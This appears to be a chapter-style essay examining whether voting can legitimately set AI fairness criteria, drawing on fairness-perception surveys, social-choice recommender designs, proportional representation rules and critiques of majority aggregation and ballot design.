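Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists several reasons why people favor basing an AI system's values on those of society. Designers may not want to impose their own values on everyone, may expect better results from considering many people's views, or may simply want to leave ethics to others. Baum notes that few such systems exist and that researchers are their main users. WeBuildAI was one attempt to put the idea into practice. *EARN Fairness*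 (2024) describes it as a framework that used voting to build an algorithm for distributing food donations fairly.

### What people choose when asked

Surveys give some idea of how such votes might turn out. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States for *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024). Respondents chose the most appropriate of four fairness criteria for each of three decisions: hiring, a school art award and an employee award. Two of the criteria were demographic parity and equalized odds. The others were equal opportunity, which requires equal selection rates only among qualified people, and "quantitative parity", which requires selecting the same number of people from each group.

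The researchers kept only respondents who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 1,533 of the 4,000.

| Country | Respondents kept | Most frequent choice | Same choice in all three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Equalized odds | 37.2% |
| France | 241 | Quantitative parity | 34.6% |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity | 40.1% |
| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity | 30.3% |

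Country made more difference than gender or religion. The French respondents' favorite was quantitative parity, which corresponds to balanced diversity because it would give each group 110 places in the training program. Demographic parity corresponds to representative diversity. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French affirmative action practices may explain the French preference. They add that some people may have picked quantitative parity because it is the easiest criterion to understand or because it came first in the list.

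The results are shaky for other reasons too. If all the comprehension questions had four answers, someone guessing at random would pass about 11 percent of the time, which is a lot when only 24 percent of French respondents passed. In the English questionnaire printed with the paper, the written explanation of demographic parity repeats the definition of quantitative parity, including the example of selecting 100 men and 100 women. If American respondents saw that text, it is hard to know what they thought they were rejecting. Respondents also found most of the criteria acceptable in every scenario, so asking for a single favorite may have exaggerated their disagreement.

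*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines how knowledge of group differences changes people's judgments. Participants rated the fairness of cancer detection systems for two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on the first group was 88 percent accurate, and one trained only on the second was 78 percent. Participants then rated three systems trained on both groups: one with 88 percent accuracy for everyone, one with 83 percent for everyone, and one that kept the original 88 and 78 percent.

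When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants did not know how accurate they were, participants preferred systems that treated the groups equally. When the separate models' accuracy differed by 10 points, participants on average gave the highest rating to the system that kept the difference. They clearly preferred it to the system with the average accuracy for everyone. There was weaker evidence that they preferred it to the system with 88 percent accuracy for everyone. Even a slight preference would be strange, because the 88 percent system detects cancer better in the second group and equally well in the first. Tong and colleagues think people used the separate models as a reference point. When the group with higher accuracy also had more training data, the ratings no longer differed significantly, perhaps because participants suspected that the data had caused the gap.

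Only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey met the inclusion requirements, and most of them rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. The study also compared accuracy instead of selection rates, so it does not show how people would vote on demographic parity. But it suggests that the result of a vote could depend heavily on what voters learn about the groups beforehand.

### Fairness concerns as voters

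Some recommender systems use voting rules without asking anyone to vote. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, tested a design in which several programs, called fairness agents, each rank the available items by one fairness goal. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) explains that when a user arrives, the system first chooses which agents take part, then combines their rankings with those of an ordinary recommender.

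Suppose the recommender ranks four films A, B, C and D, and only C has a female director. An agent that promotes films directed by women moves C to the front and leaves the others in order. The researchers' version of the Borda count gives the recommender a weight of 0.6 and the agent a weight of 0.4. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four positions, A scores 2.6, C 1.8, B 1.6 and D 0, so C rises from third place to second.

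Aird and colleagues gave each agent a different definition of fairness. In an experiment with film ratings, one agent's definition called for a film with a female writer or director in the first or second position. Another called for films in other languages to get as much exposure as English ones, after adjusting for the number of films in each group. A third called for a quarter of all recommendations to be films from before 1990. A second experiment used data on small loans, with agents that promoted larger loans and loans to countries and economic sectors that had trouble attracting lenders.

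The Borda count preserved the accuracy of the recommendations fairly well but improved fairness least. Copeland's rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat in pairwise votes, improved fairness more. The best method overall added a fixed bonus to the recommender's scores for the items an agent favored. On the loan data, it scored above 0.9 out of 1 for overall fairness with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Its success fits Sen's view that extra information helps, since it uses scores and not just rankings.

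Later work uses the idea but reports practical difficulties. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) applies it to matching people with jobs, and notes that rules based on pairwise majorities favor the majority's choice, while the Borda count also tends to help niche goals. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left the design out of its comparison because the agents would have needed separate calibration for each of four data sets. *Fair Agents* (2026) uses language models to represent the different parties, but notes that systematic tests of voting rules are still lacking for such systems.

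These systems combine different fairness goals without first requiring agreement on a single definition, but this does not mean that affected people have decided anything. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics was somewhat arbitrary and that they had not yet fully consulted the people concerned.

### Seats for minorities

A vote that selects several winners can give minorities a share of the result, depending on how the votes are counted. For example, a search company might let ten residents choose five checks for its pictures of their city. Six residents approve the same five checks, all of which are counts, such as the share of women and the share of older people. The other four belong to a religious minority and approve five different checks, such as whether pictures of their festivals show the right objects. If the checks with the most approvals win, the majority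 gets all five of its choices and the minority gets none.

Proportional rules prevent this. With ten voters and five winners, there are two voters per winner. Under a standard guarantee called proportional justified representation, if at least 2 × *k* voters all approve the same *k* checks, at least *k* winners must be checks that someone in that group approved. The four minority voters are therefore entitled to two winners.

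One rule that meets this guarantee, the method of equal shares, gives each voter an imaginary budget of half a unit. Each winning check costs one unit, which its supporters split equally. The six voters have three units between them, enough for three counts, and the four have two, enough for two of their own checks.

Bachmann and colleagues recommend electing fairness metrics with multi-winner voting rules because such rules can represent different affected groups. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026) proposes a proportional rule for elections that disallow some combinations of winners. This rule might suit votes on fairness criteria, since some criteria conflict. However, the paper reports that the rule performs worse than established ones on approval ballots, the kind used in the example.

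The guarantee does not cover a single resident with an unusual concern, because one person is too small a group to be entitled to a winner. Proportional rules are also little help with a single decision, such as whether to enforce demographic parity. For repeated decisions, Bachmann and colleagues describe a similar principle, under which a group with 20 percent of the voters should be able to influence at least 20 percent of the decisions.

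### How a majority can outvote a minority

Other ways of combining preferences can leave a minority with much less. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal for deciding whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It starts from the Moral Machine, an online project in which millions of people judged such dilemmas. From a person's answers, one estimates how much weight they give to features such as the victims' ages. These weights form an arrow, or vector, and the car follows the average of everyone's arrows:

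*C* = α*D* + (1 − α)*A*

Here *A* is the majority's arrow, *D* is the minority's, and α is the minority's share of the population. Only the direction of *C* matters. Feffer and colleagues assume that everyone within a group has the same preferences and that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions. Under these assumptions, the minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to the angle between *A* and *C* divided by the angle between *A* and *D*.

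If the minority is 30 percent of the population and the two arrows are at right angles, *C* is 23.2 degrees from *A*, and the minority wins 26 percent of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart instead, the minority wins only 12.5 percent. The minority's share of wins is always smaller than its share of the population, and it shrinks as the two groups disagree more.

The result is worse if people answer strategically. Whatever arrow the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. With a minority of 30 percent, such an equilibrium exists as long as the two groups' arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart.

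The same could happen if an institution averaged the weights people give to different fairness goals. Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. The institution could instead pick one person at random and follow their preferences. Nobody would have a reason to lie, and the minority would get its way 30 percent of the time on average. But few people would accept leaving an important decision to chance, and everyone else's views would be ignored.

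These results show that letting everyone vote does not ensure that everyone has influence. They concern particular ways of combining preferences, so they are not an argument against every kind of vote.

### Who writes the ballot and who may vote

People can vote only for the options they are given. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied how San Francisco assigns children to public schools. Families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the district assigned places using an algorithm designed to satisfy their preferences. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 it had decided to redesign the system because schools remained segregated and many families were unhappy.

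Some parents had no car and few school bus routes, so they could not realistically choose distant schools. An advisory council of African American parents wanted high-quality programs in their own neighborhoods, but parents could not ask for this by ranking existing schools. Other rankings reflected social prejudice. White, economically advantaged parents described a strong preference among their peers for a few schools, often those with more children like their own. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

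The same objection applies to votes on fairness criteria, although the San Francisco system matched children with schools and did not hold an election. People voting between demographic parity and equalized odds cannot use the ballot to ask for better schools for group *b*. Voters may also be prejudiced against a group or, as Sen warned about satisfaction, may have adapted to a disadvantage and ask for too little. A defender can reply that designers have prejudices too, and that an institution can rule out options that violate people's rights before anyone votes. Fairness would then not come from the vote alone, just as it does not come from a welfare function alone.

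The list of options can also change the winner. Suppose that, of ten voters, four choose demographic parity, three choose equal opportunity and three choose equalized odds. Demographic parity wins, even though the other six voters might all have preferred either of the other two criteria. A designer who wanted this result could get it by listing two similar alternatives. The survey by Sasaki and colleagues has the same weakness, since they suspect that respondents did not adequately distinguish equal opportunity from equalized odds.

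*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) asks people whether two particular individuals should receive the same treatment, rather than using ready-made criteria. A learning algorithm then follows their answers where it can. People who can't define fairness may still recognize an unfair case. But *EARN Fairness* warns that indirect questions hide the underlying metrics, so the result may not match what people believe. It instead explains the metrics to people and lets them negotiate.

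Before any vote, someone must also decide who may take part, how to find out what they want and how to combine their answers. Baum argues that society's values cannot settle these questions, because the answers determine what counts as society's values. If the training program let all its applicants vote, group *a* would have 800 votes and group *b* 200. People who never heard about the program, perhaps because it advertised mainly to group *a*, would have no vote. Checking demographic parity against the applicant pool leaves them out too.

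Each of these decisions also gives people a way to manipulate the result. According to Baum, designers could give votes only to their allies, ask loaded questions or draw districts to favor one side. Outsiders could spread disinformation or intimidate voters, as white Americans long did to keep Black Americans from voting. In an extreme case, killing a system's opponents would bring the system closer to the average values of the survivors. Baum concludes that judging which kinds of influence are acceptable requires an ethical standard that does not come from the vote.

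Bachmann and colleagues would let a deliberative council, advised by experts, decide how much weight each group's preferences should have. This is more open than leaving the decision to a company, but someone still has to choose the council.

### Cultural meaning and deliberation

Voting can bring in knowledge that a head count misses. If women choose between two sets of pictures of builders, they can reject the one that shows women only as toys and cartoons, even if nobody has defined what is wrong with it. But the result does not record their reasons. A Pakistani voter might reject a picture of women at a press club because they seem to be at a picnic instead of a protest. The designer would learn only that the picture was unpopular, and might replace it with another with the same fault.

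Under most voting rules, the result also doesn't depend on who cast each vote, a property called anonymity. Bachmann and colleagues question whether anonymity suits AI systems, because some people may be much more affected than others. If 90 of a search engine's 100 voters like a postcard image of a minority's festival and the 10 members of that minority find it insulting, the image wins. Giving only the minority a vote would prevent this, but someone would have to decide who belongs to it, which brings back the problems with group labels.

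A defender of voting can reply that people should talk before they vote. For San Francisco's assignment system, Robertson and Salehi recommend public discussion so that families can understand each other's needs and help decide which factors the system considers. Participants could discuss pictures much as in the South Asian workshops, explaining what the pictures mean to them and proposing checks for the ballot. To include people with little time or money, Robertson and Salehi suggest keeping meetings short and helping with transportation and childcare.

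Discussion may also make cycles less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, and evidence from 2013 that it sometimes does. People would need to agree only on how the options differ, and could still disagree about which is best. After discussing the training program, three people might see their dispute as one about how many places group *b* should get, and the median voter's choice would then win.

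That kind of agreement could prevent voting cycles, but it could also suppress cultural meaning. If everyone comes to judge pictures of a festival by how many women they show, a participant can't use that scale to object that the clothes or rituals are wrong. One remedy would be to let each community propose its own checks and then elect several with a proportional rule, which wouldn't require everyone to judge the pictures in the same way.
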